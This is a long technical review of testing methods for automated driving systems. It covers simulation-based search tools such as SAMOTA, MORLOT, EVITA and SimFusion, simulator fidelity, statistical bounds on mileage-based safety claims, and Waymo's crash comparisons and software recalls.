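The small count also reflects how researchers classify their work. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes only component-level from system-level assessment. It describes component tests as scalable but unable to capture interactions, which system tests can capture. On that view, a separate integration level is unnecessary. IEE's system ran in a full simulator, so each test took as much computation as a system-level one. It was still an integration test because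 its search looked inside the rules and its oracle distinguished failures caused by interactions from those caused by faulty features. A general search for collisions, which most of the 32 papers in the survey's table use, might have found some of the same crashes, but it would not have pointed the engineers to the rules.

End-to-end systems, described by Tang and colleagues, could reduce the problem by using one model for perception, planning and control. Such a model has no internal rules that engineers could get wrong, but this also leaves them no rules to inspect or repair. If they add emergency braking and other safeguards around the model, the system will again have competing commands.

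### Safeguards that conflict and vehicles that react to each other

Safeguards can also conflict when they are combined. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) reports simulated attacks on a system with cruise control and lane centring. The attacks used adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that make a network misread an image. The researchers added several safety mechanisms, including interventions by the driver, and found that timely intervention was important for preventing accidents but that designers need to resolve conflicts among the interventions. When a safeguard is added, its interactions with the other parts therefore need testing too.

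*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from features in one car to several cars on one road. Most simulations surround the vehicle under test with cars that follow a script or a simple model. In one of the paper's examples, an automated vehicle avoids a scripted car. When a second automated vehicle replaces the scripted car and keeps its start and destination, the two automated vehicles collide because each changes its path in response to the other.

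The program EVITA searches for scenarios with many different interactions and as few vehicles as possible. It records an interaction when a vehicle substantially changes its planned path and another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign is the likely cause. For FrenetiX, an open-source motion planner that recalculates its path at every step, EVITA adds up the distances between the old and new planned positions and counts a change if the total exceeds a threshold. For example, if the plan moves by half a metre at each of 20 future points, the total is 10 metres. For Apollo, EVITA reads the reason for the change from the planner's messages. It then sorts the changes by direction and size into the cells of a grid. A set of scenarios that fills more cells covers more kinds of interaction.

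Cavaleri and colleagues report that EVITA identified a broad range of critical scenarios and produced a greater variety of interactions than DoppelTest, the only other open-source tool they knew of for scenarios with several automated vehicles. The grid is a new measure of test adequacy, so sets of scenarios that fill more cells should also reveal more distinct faults, a standard that neuron coverage failed to meet. Unlike with neuron coverage, an engineer can interpret a gap in the grid. If the cell for sharp left swerves is empty, the engineer knows what kind of scenario to add.

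## Driving systems in simulators: fewer runs, and what each run is worth

EVITA and the search that exposed IEE's faulty integration rules both need a full simulation for every scenario they try. Simulating a complete driving system takes minutes, and there are billions of possible scenarios, so much of the research on system-level testing is about finding failures in fewer runs. This is useful only if the simulator's results are mostly right, because the failures a search finds in simulation may differ from those on a road.

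### Replacing most runs with predictions

A surrogate model approximates a simulator using less computation. It predicts from a scenario's settings how close the car would come to violating a requirement. *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) presents SAMOTA, a search program built around such models. It was tested on Pylot, an open-source driving system with separate neural networks for tasks such as finding traffic lights and tracking other road users.

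The CARLA simulator took five to ten minutes per scenario, and each search had two hours, which is enough for roughly 12 to 24 full simulations. A scenario consisted of settings such as the type of road, the weather, the density of pedestrians and the speed of other vehicles. The car had six requirements: follow the centre of its lane, avoid other vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid fixed objects, obey traffic rules and arrive on time. SAMOTA looks for at least one scenario that violates each of them:

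1. It generates six varied scenarios, runs them in CARLA and stores the results in a database.
2. For each requirement that no scenario has violated yet, it trains three surrogates on the whole database.
3. It makes new scenarios by mixing and altering old ones, and scores them with the surrogates instead of the simulator.
4. For each remaining requirement, it runs two of these scenarios in CARLA: the one with the most dangerous predicted outcome and the one on which the surrogates disagree most. It adds the results to the database.
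5. It takes the 20% of stored scenarios that came closest to violating a requirement, sorts them into clusters of similar scenarios and trains a new surrogate on each cluster.
6. It searches around each cluster with that surrogate, runs the best candidate from each in CARLA, and returns to step 2.

The three surrogates in step 2 are a Gaussian process, a polynomial and a small neural network. SAMOTA averages their predictions, and gives more weight to those with smaller errors on the database:

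*weight of surrogate i = (E − eᵢ) / ((k − 1) × E)*

Here eᵢ is the error of surrogate i, E is the sum of the errors and k is the number of surrogates. With errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the weights are about 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. Suppose the surrogates predict 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for a new scenario, on a scale where higher means more dangerous. The combined prediction is about 0.63, and the uncertainty is the largest gap between two predictions, 0.7. A gap that wide suggests the database holds few similar scenarios, so fully simulating this one should improve the surrogates more than simulating one on which they already agree.

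Steps 5 and 6 address the problem that dangerous scenarios can lie far apart, such as a foggy bend and a slow lorry on a sunny straight. A single surrogate fitted to all of them may be inaccurate near each. In a separate trial, using one surrogate per cluster led to significantly more dangerous scenarios than using one for all the best scenarios. The type of surrogate made no significant difference.

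Ul Haq and colleagues ran 20 searches with each method. SAMOTA found violations of significantly more requirements than random search or either of two established search algorithms, one of which was FITEST, from the 2018 study of IEE's integration rules. When each SAMOTA search is compared with each random search, SAMOTA does better about 81% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The two established algorithms were not significantly better than random search, because they completed only about five rounds of improvement in two hours. SAMOTA completed more than 800 rounds, nearly all on surrogates.

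Some searches started with a database of 587 simulated scenarios. This put them ahead of the other searches for about an hour, but the advantage was gone after 80 minutes, so a team without such a database loses little. Simulating those scenarios at five to ten minutes each would take 49 to 98 hours, which the two-hour budget doesn't include.

SAMOTA runs every candidate in CARLA before counting it as a failure, so errors in the surrogates cannot create false failures. They can still waste runs or steer the search away from a real failure. SAMOTA does not check CARLA itself.

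### Changing the scenario while the car drives

SAMOTA fixes the conditions before the car sets off, but on a road the fog can thicken and the driver ahead can brake without warning. If the conditions can change at every step, one test can contain up to 2,500 changes. In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) considered it unrealistic to build accurate surrogates for inputs that long. They developed a program called MORLOT, which chooses each change while the simulation is running.

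MORLOT uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and learns which actions lead to high rewards. At each step it can change the traffic or weather around the car under test, for example by making the car in front accelerate slightly, changing a pedestrian's direction or thickening the fog. For most requirements the reward is 1/d, where d is how far the car is from violating the requirement, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the car violates it, the reward is one million.

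The program keeps one table for each of six requirements, which are close to those in the SAMOTA study. A row stands for a situation, a column for an action, and the number Q in a cell estimates the total reward that will follow. After each action, MORLOT updates the cell:

*new Q = Q + α × (r + γ × M − Q)*

where r is the reward it has just received and M is the highest value in the row for the next situation. MORLOT sets α to 0.01 and γ to 0.9. If Q is 5, r is 10 and M is 20, the new evidence points to 28, but Q rises only to 5.23. A cell moves 1% of the way at each visit, so the method has to return to the same situation many times before it learns much about it.

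To choose an action, MORLOT finds the requirement not yet violated that had the highest reward at the previous step, and takes the best action from that requirement's table. Its actions are mostly random at first, but the random share falls to 10% over the first 48 minutes of a four-hour search.

Ul Haq and colleagues tested MORLOT on TransFuser, then the highest-ranked publicly available system on a CARLA leaderboard, running ten searches on each of three routes. MORLOT found violations of significantly more requirements than random search or either of the two algorithms that SAMOTA had beaten. The difference was clearest for collisions with the car in front. MORLOT found at least one in every search on the straight road and the left turn, and in two of ten on the right turn, while the 90 searches with the other methods found none.

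### Collisions that the software did not count

Two years later, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison with random search and traced MORLOT's advantage to the test oracle. The published software had an initially undocumented setting that determined how it detected violations. By default, the software ignored the simulator's collision sensors during random search and relied on calculated distances between objects. For most collisions that the sensors registered, the calculated distance was slightly above zero, so the software did not count them. MORLOT's own code set the distance to the threshold whenever a sensor registered a collision, so its collisions counted.

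The replication ran 20 four-hour searches per method and route, with these average numbers of violations per search:

| Method | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLOT | 6.15 | 16.35 | 5.45 |
| Random search, distances only | 1.70 | 5.50 | 1.10 |
| Random search, collision sensors on | 6.20 | 15.35 | 5.30 |

With the sensors on, random search and MORLOT did not differ significantly in the requirements they violated or in how quickly they violated them, so the claim that MORLOT outperforms random search does not stand. Ul Haq and colleagues had left out most other systems on the leaderboard partly because even random search made them fail often, but in the corrected results random search makes TransFuser fail often too.

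Giamattei and colleagues also explained why MORLOT learned so little. Its program described each situation by the exact values of 19 variables, so the same situation rarely recurred, and the tables gained a new row at almost every step. The rule for choosing a table also led MORLOT, once it had violated the easy requirements, to use its remaining time trying to make the car hit fixed objects such as traffic signs. Getting the car close to these objects earned high rewards, but no search ever caused such a collision.

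The replication team then gave reinforcement learning an easier task, keeping only the requirement to avoid the car in front. They also replaced the table with a neural network, which can treat similar situations alike. The new version caused about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight road and the right turn, but significantly fewer on the left turn. There it had learned to bring the front car close to the car under test, which earned a reward at every step but seldom ended in a crash.

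Reinforcement learning can beat random search, but the benefit depends on the route and the reward. The number of collisions may also overstate that benefit. On all three routes, the typical crash happened because the front car had stopped partly in the lane and TransFuser did not avoid it, so twice as many collisions could be twice as many examples of the same weakness.

### Choosing the next run, and the simulator for it

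Bayesian optimisation also uses a surrogate, but picks one run at a time and updates the surrogate after each. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, applied it to a motion planner on a simulated two-lane highway. They prefer it to reinforcement learning for development work because a program like MORLOT must be retrained whenever the driving system changes. Ul Haq and colleagues had hoped to reuse their tables for later versions of the driving system, but left that to future work.

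For every untried scenario, the surrogate gives a predicted danger μ and an uncertainty σ. One rule for choosing the next run is to maximise the probability of improvement:

*PI = Φ((μ − y⁺ − ξ) / σ)*

Here y⁺ is the most dangerous result so far, ξ is an optional margin and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the number in brackets into a probability. Suppose y⁺ is 0.8 and the margin is zero. A scenario with μ = 0.7 and σ = 0.1 has a 16% chance of exceeding 0.8, while one with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5 has a 27% chance. The rule picks the second, although its predicted danger is lower, because that prediction is much less certain. The main experiments used another rule, Thompson sampling, which draws a random curve that fits the results so far and simulates the scenario where that curve peaks.

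Awasthi and colleagues report that their method found the dangerous regions with one to two orders of magnitude fewer simulations than a full grid. But a full grid is a weak baseline. Five settings with ten values each produce 100,000 grid points, while random search needs about 50 runs on average to find one dangerous scenario if 2% of scenarios are dangerous, regardless of the number of settings. Their searches could also stop once they had found an example in every dangerous region revealed by the grid. An engineer who hasn't run the grid can't tell when to stop, because they don't know how many regions there are. The planner is a conventional controller that calculates its path from equations, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about learned components.

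Within a run, Naziri and Stocco's forecasting method predicts where the car could be a moment later. It treats predictions that end badly as near misses and tries small variations of the scenario around them.

A more recent idea is to keep the simulation but use a simpler simulator, which needs less computation, where its verdict is likely to be the same. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) pair a simulator that calculates detailed physics and sensor data with one that simplifies them. They first ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator, recorded whether the verdicts agreed, and trained a classifier to predict agreement from a scenario's settings. During a search, SimFusion uses the simpler simulator if the predicted probability of agreement exceeds 0.8, and the detailed one otherwise.

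The classifier has a simpler job than SAMOTA's surrogates because it predicts only whether extra detail would change the verdict, not what the car will do. The team tested SimFusion on Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, in two scenarios: a pedestrian crossing the road and a slower car cutting in. They also tested it on FrenetiX, the motion planner from the EVITA study, during a highway lane change. The table shows the average number of failures per search that the more detailed simulator confirmed, with the average time per test in brackets.

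| Method | Pedestrian | Cut-in | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 17 (16 s) | 0 (15 s) | 6 (80 s) |
| Costly simulator only | 76 (30 s) | 129 (28 s) | 16 (320 s) |
| Costly simulator with a surrogate | 164 (35 s) | 88 (14 s) | 37 (81 s) |
| SimFusion | 247 (27 s) | 177 (30 s) | 44 (184 s) |

SimFusion found the most failures in all three scenarios, and it ran 31% fewer simulations in the slower simulator than the searches that used only that simulator. Collecting the paired runs for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. Including that time, spread over six searches, raised SimFusion's average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still less than the surrogate method's 99 seconds. A team that retrains its driving system would at least have to check that the classifier is still accurate.

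Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gains to the classifier, but their results suggest it played a smaller role. For FrenetiX, SimFusion found 22% more failures than a version that chose between the two simulators at random. That random version must therefore have found about 36 failures per search, more than twice as many as the compute-intensive simulator alone. Speed doesn't explain all of the gains either. In the cut-in scenario, SimFusion ran fewer tests than the compute-intensive simulator alone and took slightly longer on each, yet found more failures.

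### What a count of failures can support

About 60% of SimFusion's tests in the pedestrian scenario ended in failure. Like the share of errors among DeepGD's chosen images, this figure does not estimate a failure rate.

Finding more failures doesn't even guarantee finding more kinds of failure. Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures from all methods into clusters of similar behaviour. In the pedestrian scenario, the surrogate method found more than twice as many failures as the compute-intensive simulator alone, but its failures covered 11% of the clusters, compared with 60% for the simulator. SimFusion covered 94%, although its failures were spread less evenly among the clusters than those of the other two methods.

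Testers can estimate a failure rate from deliberately dangerous tests if they know how strongly they favoured each scenario. The method is called importance sampling:

*failure rate ≈ (1/N) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failed runs x*

where N is the number of runs, p(x) is how often scenario x occurs in traffic and q(x) is how often the testers chose it. Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 is very close, and that testers devote half of 1,000 runs to close ones. If 200 of those runs fail and no others do, each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated rate is 200 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is one failure in 25,000 cut-ins. A thousand cut-ins drawn at random from traffic would probably have included no failure at all.

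The searches described here don't supply q, because each new scenario depends on the results of earlier ones. Testers have to get p from records of real traffic, and an error in it causes a proportional error in the result. If close cut-ins are ten times as common as the testers think, so are the failures that result from them.

A search that finds no failures is no easier to interpret. No search in the MORLOT study or its replication made TransFuser hit a fixed object, but Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this mainly to those objects' distance from the road. These searches do provide examples of failures, and one genuine example of the car hitting a pedestrian is enough to refute a claim that it always avoids them.

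### The same test in two simulators

Whether a failure found in simulation is genuine depends on the simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran a search-based test of a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators. The search found dangerous scenarios in both, but the same scenario could lead to different safety violations and movements of the car and the pedestrian. Sorokin and colleagues cite the study as evidence that conclusions from a single simulator are unreliable, since some failures come from the simulator rather than the system under test.

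Physical tests show a similar gap. In *Mind the Gap!*, many results carried over between the model car and its simulated counterpart, but the two did not always drive alike. A small car on an indoor track is also much simpler to simulate than a full-sized car in traffic.

Small errors in a simulator's physics can reverse a test result. Suppose a car is travelling at 16 metres per second towards a pedestrian standing 17 metres ahead. If the simulated car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 16 metres and passes the test. If the real car brakes at only 7 metres per second squared, it needs 18.3 metres and would hit her.

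Simulators that need little computing power leave out much more than that. The one for Autoware Mini gives the driving system the exact positions of obstacles and the true state of traffic lights, so it doesn't test the car's perception software. If a system's learned components are in its perception software, such a simulator misses the parts that are hardest to verify by other means.

In the SimFusion study's paired runs, the two kinds of simulator gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but nearly all of that agreement was on passes. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. The paper's main text says that the low-compute simulators missed failures more often than they raised false alarms, but the rates in a footnote imply the opposite. Either way, the low-compute simulators caught at most about a quarter of the failures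 that the high-compute simulators found, and at most about a quarter of their own alarms were correct.

SimFusion confirms its reported failures in the slower simulator, which removes the false alarms but requires extra runs. Missed failures are harder to catch, because nobody rechecks a scenario that passed. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator and reran them in the slower one, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% failed for FrenetiX. Those rates may be acceptable for a search that only needs examples of failures, but not for a claim that the car is safe in the scenarios it passed.

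A more detailed simulator reduces both kinds of error but leaves time for fewer tests. In the lane-change scenario, six hours allowed about 273 tests in the less detailed simulator and 70 in the more detailed one. The more detailed simulator is also only a reference point, since a failure reproduced in it has still been shown only in simulation.

### The same test twice in one simulator

A simulation is flaky if the same scenario can pass on one run and fail on the next. This can happen when the simulator and the driving system run as separate programs, and small differences in timing change which camera image the system receives before it acts. Flakiness raises R, the number of repetitions in the cost formula. If a scenario fails in 30% of runs, three runs have a 66% chance of revealing the failure and ten have a 97% chance.

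Searches are especially vulnerable to this problem because they keep the most extreme results. Suppose each of 400 safe scenarios has a 1% chance of a spurious failure. The search would report about four failures that don't reflect the car's usual behaviour, and would use more runs on variations of them. Rerunning each reported failure removes most of these and takes few extra runs. Finding the scenarios that passed by luck would mean rerunning every pass too.

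Sorokin and colleagues repeated scenarios in the computationally demanding simulators when the outcomes were inconsistent, and their preliminary experiments showed no substantial flakiness. Repeating a whole search, as all these studies do, shows how much the search method depends on its random choices, but not whether any one scenario would fail again.

### Voting, calibration and learned simulators

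One way to make verdicts more reliable is to combine several simulators. Biagiola and colleagues, and Sorokin and colleagues in earlier work, used groups of detailed simulators to identify failures that only one of them produces. The effect depends on the voting rule. Suppose each simulator wrongly fails 10% of safe scenarios and wrongly passes 20% of dangerous ones, and that their errors are independent:

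| Rule for reporting a failure | False alarms | Missed failures | Runs per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 10% | 20% | 1 |
| Both of two | 1% | 36% | 2 |
| Either of two | 19% | 4% | 2 |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% | 3 |

Requiring two simulators to agree on a failure suits a team that wants fewer false alarms, but it nearly doubles the number of missed failures. Requiring a majority of three reduces both, but takes three times as many runs as using one simulator. Real simulators would do less well than the table suggests, because their errors are not independent. For example, if all three show rain as a light haze, they will all miss the same failures.

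Calibration compares the simulator with physical tests instead of with other simulators. Engineers drive a manoeuvre on a test track, simulate it, and adjust quantities such as tyre grip and brake delay until the two match. They can also check a search's results on the track. PEGASUS, a highway-driving project described by Awasthi and colleagues, used simulation to find critical ranges of settings and then examined those ranges on test tracks. This limits the expensive physical tests to a few scenarios. But these checks mostly catch false alarms, where the system fails only in simulation, since a team has little reason to take a scenario to the track if the system passed it in the simulator. To catch failures the simulator missed, the team would need to track-test a random sample of the passed scenarios.

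Engineers can also calibrate a simulator's braking better than its pedestrian behaviour. They can measure a stopping distance to within centimetres, but they have no comparable measurement for whether simulated pedestrians hesitate, turn back or run as real ones do.

Learned world models are neural networks trained on recorded driving to generate the next camera images or traffic movements in response to the car's actions. Nobody has to write rules for how rain looks or how pedestrians behave, and the results can be more realistic than hand-built scenes. However, a world model is itself a learned component without a precise specification, so it needs testing too. It is likely to be least accurate in situations that are rare in its training data, and crashes and near misses are rare in ordinary driving. A search for failures targets those situations, so it may find errors in the world model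 as easily as errors in the car.

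## Robotaxis on public roads: how many miles a safety claim needs

Testing on public roads avoids doubts about simulator fidelity because the traffic, weather and pedestrians are real. But testers can't safely make dangerous situations more common there, so they have to drive until enough of them occur. A short calculation shows how many miles that takes.

### From no failures to a bound

Suppose a system fails in each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves this outcome a 5% chance satisfies

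*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

*p ≈ 3/n*

A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 trials, the bound is 1%. A trial can be a mile or an hour of driving, if the risk is the same in each. If failures occur, the 3 rises to 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 17 after ten.

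In their 2016 report *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used this kind of reasoning to estimate how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. At the time, about 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

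Showing that the cars are slightly safer takes far more miles, because the difference has to exceed what chance could produce. A fleet that causes 5% fewer deaths would have to drive more than 90 billion miles to show it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. Paddock told GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

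Crashes are much more common than deaths, so comparing crash rates takes fewer miles. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) read off RAND's graph that a million miles would be enough. A hundred cars could drive that in a year. In the same discussion, Thomas (2016) added that the cars must encounter the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

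### Failure rates too low to test

Sifakis's standard for safety-critical tasks, one failure per hundred million hours, is stricter still. Demonstrating it would take 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, which is about 34,000 years for one vehicle or 34 years for a thousand running continuously. Sifakis considers the standard currently impossible to achieve with AI components. Human drivers don't come close to it either, since the US death rate at 25 miles per hour is roughly 27 deaths per hundred million hours.

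Two papers made the general argument in 1993, before anyone applied it to neural networks. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli also argued that using two separately written programs would not avoid the testing. If each program fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so the failures may not be independent. To show that joint failures are this rare, a team would need about as much testing as the original claim required.

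Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after a long run without failures. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without a failure,

*probability of no failure in the next s hours = t / (t + s)*

When s equals t, this is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. It has only about a 1% chance of surviving the next 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as a careful development process or a good record with similar products, can justify more confidence, but they doubted that it could make up a gap of several orders of magnitude.

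### Adding what was known before the first mile

*Driving to Safety* treats a car as if only its mileage were known. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later discussion on the same mailing list, a co-author of one reply objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without "abundant precautions", which justify some confidence before it drives. The reply is about how much the miles add to that confidence.

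Bayesian statistics can combine the two, but the usual method needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend such a list. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most some low value ε. The method then assumes the least favourable probabilities that fit this statement. To test the claim that the rate is no higher than p, it places the favourable share θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where an unsafe car is most likely to get through the test unnoticed. After n miles without a failure,

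*confidence in the claim = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))*

Let p be the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε a tenth of that. The miles needed for 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers are then:

| Confidence beforehand that the cars are ten times safer | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
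| 95% | None |

Good prior evidence can make most of the driving unnecessary. The last row also shows the method's weakness: an assessor who is confident enough at the start needs no miles, and the formula doesn't check whether that confidence is justified. For a learned component, the confidence has to come largely from simulated driving and other tests, which have gaps of their own. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the assessor's prior confidence.

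### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, now has about 200 times the mileage that Paddock mentioned. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's own safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets, which excludes freeways:

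| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate Waymo crashes | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 77–85% |

The last two columns follow from the published percentages and differences. The intervals treat the human rate as exact. Three serious crashes are enough to support a conclusion because human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, and chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap.

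Individual cities are harder to judge. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it had none in either. In Los Angeles, the 3/n bound is 0.04 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, with far fewer miles, the bound is 0.35 and the human rate is 0.22, so the cars could have a higher serious-crash rate than human drivers and still have had no serious crash.

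Deaths are still too rare in any city to compare Waymo with human drivers. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. At the 2016 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely reach the bound. At 25 miles per hour, that mileage is about 11 million hours of driving, less than 4% of what Sifakis's target requires.

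Waymo fills the gap partly with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars wouldn't repeat those drivers' mistakes, but it can't reveal deaths from mistakes that human drivers rarely make.

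### How Waymo built the human benchmark

Counting crashes per mile can make robotaxis look worse than human drivers when they are equally safe. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, although each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has done equally well, but its crash rate would appear to be twice as high. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both groups.

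Waymo calculates crash rates for human drivers from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense parts of a city. Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, while robotaxi companies must report nearly all of theirs to the government. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

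The benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers and old cars. It is therefore suitable for judging whether robotaxis improve on present traffic, but a careful driver in a new car is a harder comparison. An insurance study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, found that across 25 million miles Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. No comparable figures exist for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

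Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Other researchers can check the crash counts against public federal records, but the mileage comes from Waymo.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in a separate study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed 736 crashes of automated vehicles from several companies and judged which of them an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They kept 22%, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. With 64 crashes,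 the uncertainty from chance alone gives the 68% figure a range of roughly 59% to 75%.

The IIHS result varied more between cities than Waymo's headline figures suggest. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage and could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data itself in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

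Together, these analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the surface streets where they have driven most.

### Faults that the crash rates didn't reveal

During the same period, Waymo recalled its software several times. Most of the faults that led to these recalls had caused no collisions, so they did not affect the crash rates.

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on while children could still be crossing. Waymo explained the cause in a filing to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The software already had a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users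 will do. As a result, the software could treat a car that had correctly stopped as being in the way and make it drive on. Waymo's tests before the release had not caught this interaction between features, which is the kind that the IEE studies searched for.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, shortly after the release reached most of the fleet. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Topka, who directs the agency's defect investigations, later asked Waymo about a letter that documented 19 cases in Austin. Waymo's engineers traced the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

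The problem continued after the update. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Five human drivers passed the same bus. Testing the driving software alone could not have caught this failure, because the system also includes the assistant.

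In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix because most of the reported incidents of cars passing buses had happened after it. The fix may still have helped, since the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and nearly a year had passed since.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures, but on 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, improved how the software recognises construction zones and prioritises hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.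 It resumed freeway driving from 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, The Straits Times reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the state had already imposed one restriction and that Waymo had taken corrective action after May. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in other states and filed a new recall, but had no remedy for it by 20 November.

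Waymo's long record was little help here, because the company had launched freeway service only in 2025 and its published comparison excludes freeways. Checking a repair by driving also takes many miles. Suppose cars wrongly entered a closed lane once per million freeway miles before an update. Three million miles without an incident would show only that the update hadn't made things worse. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 30 million miles without an incident.

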